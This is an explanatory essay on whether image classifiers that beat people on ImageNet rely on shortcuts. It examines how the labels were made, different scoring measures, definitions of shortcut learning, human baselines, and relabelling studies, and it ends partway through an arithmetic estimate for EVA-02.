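# Do image classifiers that beat humans on ImageNet rely on shortcuts?

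## ImageNet, the claim of beating humans, and what a shortcut is

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with the name of an object in it. Researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a class name. *ImageNet* (Deng and colleagues, 2009) presented the collection, which by August 2014 held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most published scores come from a smaller set made for a yearly contest and described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Researchers usually mean the 2012 version of this smaller set when they say "ImageNet". It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for public testing, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private. Every image has exactly one official label.

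*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that its neural networks, given five guesses per picture, missed the official label on 4.94% of the test images, compared with 5.1% for a trained human annotator. The paper added that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general.

An ImageNet score does not show which properties of a picture a classifier's answers depend on. A program that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will do well on ordinary photographs of cows, most of which show a pasture, but will fail on a cow on a beach. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Whether classifiers reached their ImageNet scores through shortcuts depends partly on the classifiers and partly on what the official labels record.

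### How the labels came about

The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree from general to specific. The contest's organizers picked 1,000 of these sets so that none sits above another in the tree. Because "whippet" is a class, for example, "dog" is not. For 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, and 120 of the 1,000 are now dog breeds.

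ImageNet's makers collected the pictures from the internet by entering each class's synonyms into several search engines. To get more results, they added words from the parent entry in WordNet when the class's own definition also used them, so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then filtered the results. Each worker saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and marked the pictures that contained an object of that class. The instructions encouraged workers to accept a picture even if it was cluttered or held many objects. Several people judged each picture, and it stayed in the dataset if a convincing majority marked it. The number of votes needed varied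 with the class. Russakovsky and colleagues remark that a picture for the class "Burmese cat" might need five votes, while one for the general class "cat" needs far fewer.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that each picture's label is the WordNet entry behind the search query that found it, so the label exists before a person looks at the picture. A worker could reject a picture but could not move it to a better class, and did not know what the other classes were.

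Search engine mistakes can survive this filter. Suppose a search for "Norfolk terrier" returns a picture of a Norwich terrier. ImageNet has 24 terrier classes and few workers could tell them all apart, so most workers accept the picture and it enters the dataset under the wrong breed. When a picture shows several objects, its label can depend on the search query even if no worker makes a mistake. If a search for "mouse" returns a photograph of a cluttered desk with a mouse on it, workers rightly confirm it, but they would also have confirmed it for "desk". For some pairs of classes, only the query could decide the label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) lists "laptop" and "notebook" among the classes whose images can't be told apart by appearance or meaning.

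The makers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 annotation errors, a precision of 99.7%. But they checked whether each label fit its picture, and the desk photograph would pass that check under either name. The check cannot show that a label is the only good one, or the one a person would have picked.

### Three ways to score one picture

A photograph of a desk with an open laptop and a mouse might have the official label "mouse" because it came from a search for "computer mouse". Reviewers who re-examine it might accept five labels: mouse, laptop, notebook, desk and computer keyboard. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a classifier's most confident guess is the official label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the official label is among its five most confident guesses. Multi-label accuracy is the share for which its most confident guess is any label that reviewers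 accept. Four imaginary classifiers would score as follows on this photograph.

| Classifier | Five guesses, most confident first | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mouse, laptop, desk, notebook, computer keyboard | right | right | right |
| B | laptop, notebook, desk, mouse, computer keyboard | wrong | right | right |
| C | laptop, notebook, desk, computer keyboard, monitor | wrong | wrong | right |
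| D | printer, modem, monitor, mouse, joystick | wrong | right | wrong |

An ImageNet picture can fit several labels. One validation picture of a desk has the official label "monitor", but the raters Beyer and colleagues hired also accepted "mouse", "desk", "desktop computer", "lamp", "studio couch" and "computer keyboard".

The contest used top-5 because of pictures like these. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple: a program has no way to know which of the two to name, so they let it name five. If d_ij is 0 when guess j for image i matches the official label and 1 when it does not, then over N images

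error = (1/N) Σ_i min_j d_ij,

which is the share of images on which none of the five guesses matches. The allowance has a price. On a picture of a single object the extra guesses have nothing else to name, and Tsipras and colleagues found that top-5 inflates accuracy there by accepting several wrong answers along with the right one. Classifier D profits from this.

Multi-label accuracy avoids both problems but needs new human judgements, and how researchers collect them matters. Beyer and colleagues took candidate labels from the predictions of six models, added the official label, and asked five raters per task whether each candidate was present. To save effort, they sent only 24,889 of the 50,000 validation images to raters and kept the official label without review wherever all the models agreed with it. They dropped the 3,163 images for which no label remained, which left 57,553 labels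 for 46,837 images. This method is sensible for most purposes, but it leaves a gap for a study of shortcuts because nobody reviews an image when every model reproduces a bad label using the same cue.

Label sets also differ in how accuracy is calculated. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes a common procedure that discards images reviewers found problematic, counts a guess as right if reviewers marked it correct or unclear, and averages the accuracies of the individual classes. Two multi-label figures for the same classifier can therefore differ even when both are correct.

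### Shortcuts as decision rules

All these measures count right answers, and different rules can produce the same right answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) base their definition of a shortcut on this fact in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a trained network as a decision rule that assigns a class to every input image, and illustrate the possible rules with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The rules for such a task form four sets, each inside the one before.

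1. All possible rules. Most are useless, such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel, since moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that get the training images right. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fail on new images of exactly the same kind.
3. Rules that also pass an ordinary test, on new images drawn in the same way as the training images. Here there are at least three: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars).
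4. The intended rule, which is to go by shape, and which still works when the stars and moons move or change size.

A shortcut is a rule that works on new images similar to the training images but fails on other images where the intended rule would still work. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell stars from moons in images where location also predicted the class. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer predicted the class, so it had learned to classify by location. They concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations.

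ImageNet's own test is an ordinary test in this sense, because its makers collected the validation and test images with the same strategy of queries and worker votes as the training images. A high score therefore puts a classifier's rule in the third set but doesn't show whether it is in the fourth. To find out more, researchers need a distribution shift, meaning test images that differ in kind from the training images. The shift also has to break the correlation that the suspected shortcut relies on. Stars and moons of random size would expose a rule that counts pixels but not one that goes by location, so passing one shifted test rules out only one suspected shortcut.

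*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a link between the label and something irrelevant to the task, from a shortcut, which appears only when a model relies on that link. Counting how many cow photographs in ImageNet contain grass therefore doesn't show whether any classifier uses the grass to recognize cows. Of two networks trained on the same data, one may learn a shortcut that the other does not. Convolutional networks, the type that dominated ImageNet in the 2010s, apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented such a network from learning the location rule.

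Whether a network learns a cue depends only partly on how well the cue predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports experiments that separately varied how predictive a feature is and how available it is, meaning roughly how easily a network can extract it from the input. Vision networks in practical use could be more sensitive to features outside the core of the task than those features' predictive value justified. The bias toward available features was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and it grew with depth. A network may therefore rely on an easily extracted cue even when the input contains a more predictive one.

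### The formal version

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state the idea in terms of probability. Their own subject is the choice of optimisation algorithms, but nothing in the definition depends on it. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and let y be the right answer. The split qualifies if two conditions hold:

in training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)

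in deployment: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

In training, the spurious feature adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature gives, but it adds none when people use the model. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on the spurious feature.

An example with invented figures shows the mechanism. A classifier is trained to identify hummingbirds in blurred photographs of small birds. Judging by the bird's visible shape alone, the chance that it is a hummingbird is 50%. But 90% of the blurred training birds next to a feeder are hummingbirds, so in training the presence of a feeder raises the chance to 90%. In a garden where every species visits the feeder, the chance is 50% whether or not the feeder is in the photograph. A model that still answers "hummingbird" whenever there is a feeder will be wrong half the time.

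This formal definition is narrower than the one Geirhos and colleagues give. It covers only signals that improve on the core feature, while their nested sets also cover signals that replace it without improving on it. In the stars and moons task, shape alone determines the answer in every training image, so location adds nothing and the first condition fails, even though the network relied on location. A signal that improves on the core feature can lift a classifier above an observer who reads that feature perfectly, whereas a substitute can help only against observers who read it imperfectly, as most people do when distinguishing 24 kinds of terrier.

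ImageNet's labels create many opportunities for the first kind of shortcut. The objects in the desk photograph fit at least five official labels, and the search query determined which one the picture got. Any trait that distinguishes the pictures a search engine returns for "mouse", perhaps a close viewpoint, gives information about the official label beyond what the objects give. Outside the benchmark, no search query determines the right answer, so the trait doesn't help.

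The formula assumes that features are already divided into core and spurious, but researchers have not agreed on how to divide them. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut and describes three definitions in use. The first is a feature that predicts well on ordinary test data but fails under distribution shift. The second is a feature whose link to the label is not causal. The third is a non-robust feature, a pattern whose link to the label can be reversed by a change too small for people to notice. In real cases, a feature can be a shortcut under one definition but not another. The texture of a cat's fur belongs to the cat, so its link to the label is not an accident of the background, but a rule that uses only texture fails on a picture of a cat with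 an elephant's skin.

Li and colleagues define shortcuts for tasks with two classes. They compare pairs of images that agree on one feature and differ on the other, and check which feature the model's errors follow. One of their theorems says that if a fully reliable core feature exists, any model whose accuracy falls between zero and one has some shortcut relative to it. This is too broad to settle anything about ImageNet, because no classifier is perfect there and every one would count as using shortcuts. It is more useful to ask which signals a classifier relies on and how much of its score depends on them.

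### Four claims that need different evidence

The statement that classifiers beat people on ImageNet by taking shortcuts combines four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: a model outscores people, it uses signals people do not use, those signals account for its lead, and using them is not correct classification.

Showing that a model outscores people requires test scores for both on the same images, under the same measure. The choice of people matters too, because someone who has never heard of half the classes will lose for that reason alone. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people on the task and scored them and a wide range of models by multi-label accuracy.

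A score of that sort cannot show whether the model uses the same signals as people. Geirhos and colleagues describe a tacit assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. They give the example of rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours on the walls of a maze. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. A similar test for classifiers removes a suspected cue from the image, or sets two cues against each other, and compares how the answers of models and people change. The test needs human participants because people also use context. They recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, though missing context harms their answers much less than it harms the models'. Audits of a trained network's internal features can suggest which cues to test.

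It is harder to establish how much of the lead comes from the unfamiliar signals. A classifier may respond to grass in a photo of a cow and still recognize the cow when the grass is removed. Researchers can build a classifier that has access only to the suspected signal. A high score shows that the signal is sufficient, but not that ordinary classifiers use it. Researchers can also remove the signal and measure how much the lead shrinks, which again requires human scores on the altered images. The 2015 lead was 0.16 percentage points. A signal that decided two images in a thousand would have been enough to produce it, and so would better knowledge of dog breeds, which is not a shortcut.

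Beyer and colleagues came close to measuring this for the quirks of the labels. Pictures with a desktop computer usually also show a monitor (87%) and a keyboard (78%). Picking at random among the valid labels would give the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two of the leading classifiers of 2020 gave it 71.1% of the time. Something in the pictures beyond the list of objects must predict which label they carry. It could be something harmless, such as the framing, which a person might notice too. Under top-5 scoring, most confusions between objects in the same picture don't count as errors, so the result casts more doubt on later gains in top-1 accuracy than on the 2015 announcement.

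Claiming that a classifier using such signals is not classifying correctly requires a standard of correctness as well as data. Tests on unfamiliar images show how much accuracy a rule loses once the correlation behind it breaks, and that counts heavily against a rule like "grass means cow". Geirhos and colleagues argue further that a dataset is useful only as long as it is a good proxy for the ability people care about, and that a lookup table would reproduce the labels just as well. They also grant that in medicine people may want a machine to use a better rule than the human one. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether fur texture is a fair way to recognise a cat, if one thinks the task is to recognise objects as people do and the other thinks it is to name them reliably wherever the classifier will be used.

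## How people and machines scored on the same test

The 5.1% human error rate that He and colleagues compared their networks with in 2015 came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford. Russakovsky, Karpathy and their colleagues wanted to know how people would do against GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest. Karpathy (2014) described how he ended up taking the test himself in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*.

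### One person and 1,500 photographs

Karpathy built a web page that showed one test image next to a list of all 1,000 classes. Each class name came with 13 example pictures from the training set, and the page grouped similar classes, such as motor vehicles, together. The labeller could scroll through the list or search it by text, and then clicked on five classes, which were scored by the contest's top-5 rule.

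Labelling the images was hard even for people who had worked with the dataset for years. Karpathy considered hiring online workers and then undergraduates before holding a labelling session for the experts in his lab. He tried using GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list of classes to about 100, but people kept overlooking the right class and got 13–15% of the images wrong. In the end he practised on 500 validation images and labelled 1,500 test images himself, at about one a minute. Some dogs, birds and monkeys took him several minutes each. A second expert practised on 100 images and labelled 258.

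Karpathy missed 5.1% of his images and GoogLeNet missed 6.8% of the same ones, a difference that Russakovsky and colleagues found statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.022). The second expert missed 12.0% of a smaller sample, on which GoogLeNet missed 5.8%. Five people with no training tried the public version of the interface for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Their top-5 error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. They were not a random sample, and they had no time limit.

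The published counts imply that Karpathy made 76 errors and GoogLeNet 102. Russakovsky and colleagues reviewed the errors by hand and sorted most of them by cause.

| Cause of error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Similar species or breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Did not realise the class was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
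| Object very small or thin | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, statue, toy or other abstract depiction | 0 | 6 |

Gaps in what Karpathy had learned about the classes account for 50 of his 76 errors (the top three rows). For example, a labeller who sees 13 pictures of black Kelpies, an Australian sheepdog breed, may wrongly rule out a brown one. The second expert made nearly half of their errors by overlooking the right class.

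GoogLeNet made different kinds of errors. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed people's success with tiny objects to their use of context. For example, a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill pen. Using an object's surroundings to identify it therefore does not by itself distinguish machine vision from human vision.

### The lead of 2015

The 4.94% error that He and colleagues announced came from six networks combined, which they ran on all 100,000 test images. Their best single network missed 5.71% of the validation images. The combined result was ahead of Karpathy by 0.16 percentage points, but his score came from only 1,500 images, and another random 1,500 would have given a somewhat different one. The usual 95% margin for a proportion is

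1.96 × √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points either way. His error rate on the whole test set could plausibly have been anything from 4.0% to 6.2%. If he and the networks had been equally good, chance would still have put the networks ahead by this much or more about 40% of the time. With two more images right, Karpathy would have had an error rate of 4.93% and the lead. To bring his margin down to 0.16 points he would have had to label some 73,000 images, which is about 1,200 hours of work at his pace.

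That margin only accounts for the choice of images. The choice of person mattered much more, since the two experts' error rates were 6.9 points apart. By February 2015 several groups had beaten Karpathy's score, and he added a note to his post: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." Error rates fall with more effort and expertise. He estimated an error rate of up to 15% for labmates with little practice, and guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%.

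The two experts both labelled 204 of the same images. At least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of these, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong. The 2.4% figure is optimistic, because this way of scoring gives the pair up to ten guesses per image and assumes that they would always know whose answer to trust.

Kaiming He and colleagues acknowledged that their model's advantage lay in fine distinctions, since most people can see that a komondor is a dog or a coucal is a bird but can't name the breed or species. The model's highest error rates were on "letter opener" (49%), "spotlight" (38%) and "restaurant" (36%), and they conceded that some of the images it got wrong would not be difficult for a person.

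### Five people with a 400-page guide

Shankar and colleagues prepared people much better and scored both people and models by multi-label accuracy, which allowed only one guess per image.

The five labellers, A to E, all co-authored the study. In October 2019 they began practising on 3,000 validation images that were not in the test. Their training addressed the weaknesses that Russakovsky and colleagues had found. To learn to tell similar species apart, they made drills on dogs, terriers, monkeys, insects, rays, and marmots and beavers, with immediate feedback on each answer. To avoid overlooking classes, they built an interface that let them search the list or browse it as a tree. They had 100 example pictures per class, compared with Karpathy's 13. They also wrote a 400-page labelling guide, with detailed entries for 431 classes, and for hard cases they consulted a dog show judge with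 20 years of experience.

The test had 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that four of the study's authors had collected earlier by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. The labellers labelled the 2,000 images in shuffled order over four weeks and could consult the guide and the example pictures. The median labeller spent 36 hours on the task, and single images took from a couple of seconds to 40 minutes.

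Two features of the design could have favoured the people. First, labellers A, B and C had reviewed the test images a year earlier, when they judged the predictions of 72 models. They stayed away from the data for six months before training, and D and E had never seen the images. Second, all five labellers judged the answers after the test. The earlier review covered only classes that some model had predicted, so without a new review, a correct answer that only a person gave would have counted as an error. The labellers mixed model predictions in with the human ones and did not let anyone look up their own answers.

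The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent. Shankar and colleagues report the figures for all classes and for the 590 object classes. The figures for the other 410 classes, which are organisms and mostly animals, are approximate because they are calculated from the reported figures by assuming that each sample held one image per class.

| | ImageNet: all | Objects | Organisms | ImageNetV2: all | Objects | Organisms |
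|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 97.0 | 85 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 83 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 98.3 | 90 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 88 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 99.1 | 92 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 92 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 98.8 | 91 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 90 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 98.8 | 95 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 96 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 87 | 75.7 | 72.8 | 80 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 91 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 90 |

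The best model in the study was FixRes, a network pre-trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Three of the five people beat it on the original images, including D and E, who had not seen those images before, so earlier exposure does not explain the result. The best person, E, beat FixRes by 1.8 percentage points. A statistical test using only the images that one of the two got right and the other got wrong gave p = 0.037. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because E was the best of five people and FixRes the best of 72 models on these same images. The five people averaged 95.2%, slightly below FixRes.

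The comparison is less close for the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman performance appeared. Shankar and colleagues found that all five labellers were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than those models. The labellers had prepared far more thoroughly than Karpathy and were scored differently, with one guess per image and a fairer answer key. Still, a model that matched Karpathy under the contest's rules was clearly less accurate than well-trained people under Shankar's.

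### Dogs, other organisms and objects

On objects, every labeller beat every model, and the weakest labeller was 2 points ahead of FixRes. On organisms, FixRes beat all five people.

Much of FixRes's advantage came from dogs. Shankar and colleagues also scored everyone without the 118 dog classes, which raised the people's accuracy by 1.9 points on average and FixRes's by 0.6. Those scores imply that the five people named roughly 75% to 86% of the dogs correctly, and FixRes about 92%. On the remaining organisms, labeller E and FixRes both scored about 98%, and the other four people scored lower. The best model of 2020 therefore led the best person only on dog breeds.

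People and models also failed on different pictures. All five people misclassified the same 10 of the 2,000 images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two images, both of dogs, were on both lists. One would expect more overlap if people and models relied on the same signals with different amounts of skill, although a gap in people's knowledge of dogs explains their list well enough by itself.

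On ImageNetV2 every model lost accuracy, typically 5 to 8 points, while no labeller lost as much as one point and labeller C gained half a point. Because the labellers had practised only on the original images, their steady scores count against the simplest explanation of the models' losses, that the new photographs are harder for everybody. On objects, the best labeller now scored more than 10 points higher than FixRes.

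### Newer models, the same human answers

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, compared two newer models with labeller E on the same 1,000 validation images. They rescored E's old answers with corrected labels, which raised E's score from 97.3% to 97.4%, and did not test any new people.

| Multi-label accuracy (%) | All | Objects | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
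| Labeller E | 97.4 | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| ViT-3B | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.4 |

Both models were now ahead of E overall, and their lead came entirely from organisms. Greedy Soups got about 12 more organisms right than E and about one fewer object. ViT-3B was ahead only because organisms make up 41% of the classes. If they made up less than about 31%, E would have been ahead. ViT-3B's lead of four images means little, and Greedy Soups' lead of 12 is about the smallest that can be distinguished from chance in a sample of 1,000. The corrections may also have helped the models a little, since Vasudevan and colleagues had rechecked each of the models' mistakes and do not report rechecking E's.

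There seems to be no newer human test on the full 1,000 classes, and there is no known human baseline for the models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers still work on the benchmark, however. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tests language models that accept images on the full list of classes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents new labels for the whole validation set and scores models on them, but lists no human test among its contributions. Anyone who says that a current model beats people on ImageNet is comparing it with answers that five people gave in the winter of 2019–20, or one person gave in 2014.

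Old human answers are still useful for comparison, unlike old model scores, because people's eyesight has not changed. But E scored 97.4%, which leaves only 26 errors for a model to improve on, and some of those may depend on how reviewers judge a doubtful label. Measuring a current model's lead with any precision would take a larger test with more specialised people.

### Expertise or shortcut?

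The classes where machines outscore people are breeds and species, most likely because machines have had more practice on them. ImageNet has on average almost 1,300 training images per class, and a network goes through all of them many times, while Karpathy had 13 examples of each breed to look at. Human scores on these classes also rise with study, which suggests that people score lower because they know less about them. Shankar and colleagues consulted their dog judge but did not test the judge, so it is unknown how an expert would compare with the models on dogs. A network that can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier by the ears has learned what a breeder knows, which is not a shortcut.

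If models owed their lead to background cues, they should lead on objects too, since a boathouse has a typical setting as much as a bird does. Yet people stayed ahead on objects for years after the 2012–2014 contests, even though Russakovsky and colleagues found signs of such cues in the entries. The best entries classified very large things like boathouses and mosques well (96.4%) but were poor at marking where they were in the picture (73.4%), and the researchers concluded that distinctive backgrounds were making classification easier.

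This argument is weaker than it looks. The best people name about 99% of the objects correctly, so classifiers have almost no room to beat them, with or without shortcuts. There is much more room on dog breeds, where a classifier can improve its score by using any signal that correlates with the label, such as the shape of an ear or the kind of garden in which owners photograph a breed, and the score doesn't show which signal it used.

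At least part of FixRes's advantage on organisms was tied to the original ImageNet images. Knowledge of breeds and species should carry over to new photographs of the same kinds of animals, and none of the labellers lost more than about two points on organisms on ImageNetV2. FixRes lost about six, as much as it lost on objects, and fell behind both C and E. It is unclear whether the same is true of the models that overtook E in 2022, because Vasudevan and colleagues compared them with E only on the original validation images.

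## What models answer when the official label is wrong or arbitrary

Researchers can use wrong labels to find out what a classifier's answers depend on. One ImageNet validation picture shows a suspension bridge in front of a cliff, but its official label is "pier". A classifier that goes by the object would answer "suspension bridge" and be marked wrong. If a classifier answers "pier" instead, it may have learned something about how ImageNet's makers collected their images, because the picture contains no pier. When a label is valid but arbitrary, as with the cluttered desk, a classifier that names the official object much more often than people would may likewise be responding to traces of the search query.

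A model can also agree with a bad label without relying on a shortcut. The picture may look so much like the official class that people would make the same mistake, or the people who judged the label wrong may have been mistaken.

### Pictures of several objects

Tsipras and colleagues relabelled 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. They collected about 14 candidate labels per image from the official label and the top five predictions of ten models. Annotators first judged each label by itself, as ImageNet's original workers had done. A second group then saw the most popular labels side by side, usually fewer than five, chose one for each object and identified the main object.

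Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 showed objects from more than one class. The models' top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on these, but the drop almost disappeared when the name of any object in the picture counted as right. The models still gave the official label much more often than a random choice among the objects would have. A preference for the main object doesn't fully explain this, because the models also gave the official label much more often than a random choice would have on the 650 pictures where most annotators chose a different main object.

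The example Tsipras and colleagues give is "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the old German army. Photographs with this label usually show a soldier, and annotators tend to call the military uniform the main object, yet models answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the models have picked up a regularity of the dataset, namely that pickelhaube pictures often contain uniforms while uniform pictures rarely contain a pickelhaube. Invented figures show how strong such a regularity can be. Suppose each class has 1,300 training pictures, 80% of the pickelhaube pictures also show a uniform, and 5% of the uniform pictures also show a pickelhaube. Then 1,040 pictures with both objects have the label "pickelhaube" and 65 have the label "military uniform", so

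P("pickelhaube" | both visible) = 1,040 / (1,040 + 65) ≈ 94%.

A classifier therefore scores best by always naming the helmet. This is a mild kind of shortcut, because the classifier still has to recognise the helmet and the shortcut affects only which of two true answers it gives. People asked what is special about the picture might well name the helmet too.

Beyer and colleagues compared models with an "unbiased oracle" that picks at random among an image's valid labels. They used 253 classes where the oracle would match the official label less than 90% of the time. They left out fine-grained animal classes, where their raters often made mistakes. On "cucumber", the oracle would score 74.2%, while Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers of 2020, scored 93.2%. On "muzzle", the figures were 73.8% and 100%. VGG16, a much older network, scored below the oracle on both.

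High accuracy on a single class proves little, because a classifier can gain it by losing accuracy on another. A classifier that answered "desktop computer" for every picture containing one would get every picture with that label right, but it would get pictures labelled "monitor" wrong if they also contained a desktop computer. This could explain why the leading models did so much better than the oracle on desktop computers, even if they used only the objects themselves. It does not explain why the best models beat the oracle across the whole range when Beyer and colleagues sorted the 253 class accuracies by size. They concluded that exploiting biases in the labelling accounted for a significant fraction of the progress on ImageNet.

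However, the oracle is a weak baseline, since it is as likely to name a lamp in the corner as the computer in the middle. Search engines probably tend to return pictures in which the object searched for is prominent, so a classifier or a person would beat the oracle by naming the most prominent object. The 650 pictures of Tsipras and colleagues are better evidence because people had already said that the main object was something other than the official label.

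### Signs that models follow the picture

If classifiers could infer the search query used to find a picture, they should be able to separate classes that people cannot. Tsipras and colleagues studied pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", for which annotators accepted either name for images from both classes. The models did well on some pairs, possibly because the two searches returned different things and the models learned a real difference that the annotators missed. On other pairs, even the best models of 2020 were below 40% accuracy and none could tell the two classes apart much better than chance, so anything they had learned about how ImageNet was made did not help them there.

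Annotators were also almost as likely to accept a leading model's answer as the official label, even counting the answers ImageNet scores as errors. This held both when they judged whether the object was in the picture and when they chose the main object. The models' answers were mostly sensible, but untrained annotators could no longer tell whether a further gain in accuracy came from better recognition or a closer fit to ImageNet. The annotators' own choice of main object matched the official label on only about 80% of the images, although that label was among the options.

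Beyer and colleagues examined pictures where a model disagreed with the official label and their raters' labels supported exactly one of the two. The raters mostly sided with the official label against early models, but mostly sided with the best models of 2020. A classifier that only imitated the official labels could not usually be right when it departed from them. However, the raters chose from names that models had proposed, which may have helped the models a little.

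The same study found that later gains in accuracy on the official labels carried over less to its new multi-label score. Each extra point of official accuracy came with 0.86 points on the multi-label score among the less accurate half of its models, but 0.51 among the more accurate half. A model that switches from another valid label to the official one gains official accuracy but not multi-label score, so part of the later progress may have come from such switches.

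Vasudevan and colleagues examined the 676 apparent errors that ViT-3B made on about 20,000 validation images with several accepted labels each. A panel of five reviewed them all and found that in 298 cases the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the official label was wrong. Correcting the labels raised the model's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car without obvious taxi markings. The reviewers recognised the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design. They could confirm the answer only by using the surroundings, as people often suspect classifiers of doing.

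Of the 378 errors that remained, the panel attributed 78.3% to confusion between similar things, such as two dog breeds, and 13.8% (about 52 images, or 0.3% of the set) to spurious correlations. In one of the latter, the model answered "desktop computer" for a picture of a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no desktop computer. These are the clearest examples of errors that shortcuts would cause, but counting them cannot show how often models use shortcuts, because the count leaves out shortcuts that lead to the right answer.

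### The new labels of 2026

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026) introduces a new set of labels called ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked through the classes in related groups, with suggestions from several models, and drew a box around every object that stands out at first sight. They also rewrote class definitions to fit what the pictures show. Some corrections required research. For a snake officially labeled "Saharan horned viper", a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical.

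Judged by these labels, about 12% of the official labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The labels also show that 33.3% of images have more than one valid label. Beyer and colleagues had earlier found 14.9% and Tsipras and colleagues 21.6%, so this share depends heavily on how hard annotators look and what they count. The annotators are not wildlife experts, and they are still checking the labels.

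The table shows accuracy in percent on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label. The last four columns show accuracy measured against the new labels, with images grouped by how many valid labels they have and whether the official label is one of them.

| | Official labels, all images | New labels, all images | One label, official right | Several labels, official right | One label, official wrong | Several labels, official wrong |
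|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 48,114 | 48,114 | 28,685 | 15,279 | 2,763 | 1,387 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | 80.92 | 80.59 | 46.11 | 40.16 |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 86.74 | 88.99 | 94.23 | 92.42 | 42.60 | 35.26 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82 | 90.52 | 96.00 | 95.37 | 36.30 | 31.87 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 96.91 | 96.68 | 35.58 | 29.78 |

EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 learned the 1,000 classes from ImageNet's training labels. SigLIP 2 learned to match pictures from the web with text, and picks the class name that fits best. GPT-5.4 is a general language model that accepts images. The two models trained on ImageNet's labels are the most accurate on correctly labelled pictures and the least accurate on wrongly labelled ones. Correcting the labels also raises their accuracy the least, and EVA-02's hardly at all.

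### How often EVA-02 repeats a wrong label

The table does not give the number of times a model repeats a wrong official label, but simple arithmetic sets limits on it. EVA-02 matches the official label on 91.33% of 48,114 images, which is 43,943. If the official label is valid, an answer that matches it is also correct by the new labels. The correctly labelled images can therefore supply no more matches than EVA-02 has correct answers there, which is 27,799 on single-label images and 14,772 on multi-label ones. The remaining matches must come from the 4,150 images with a wrong label:

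43,943 − 27,799 − 14,772 = 1,372.

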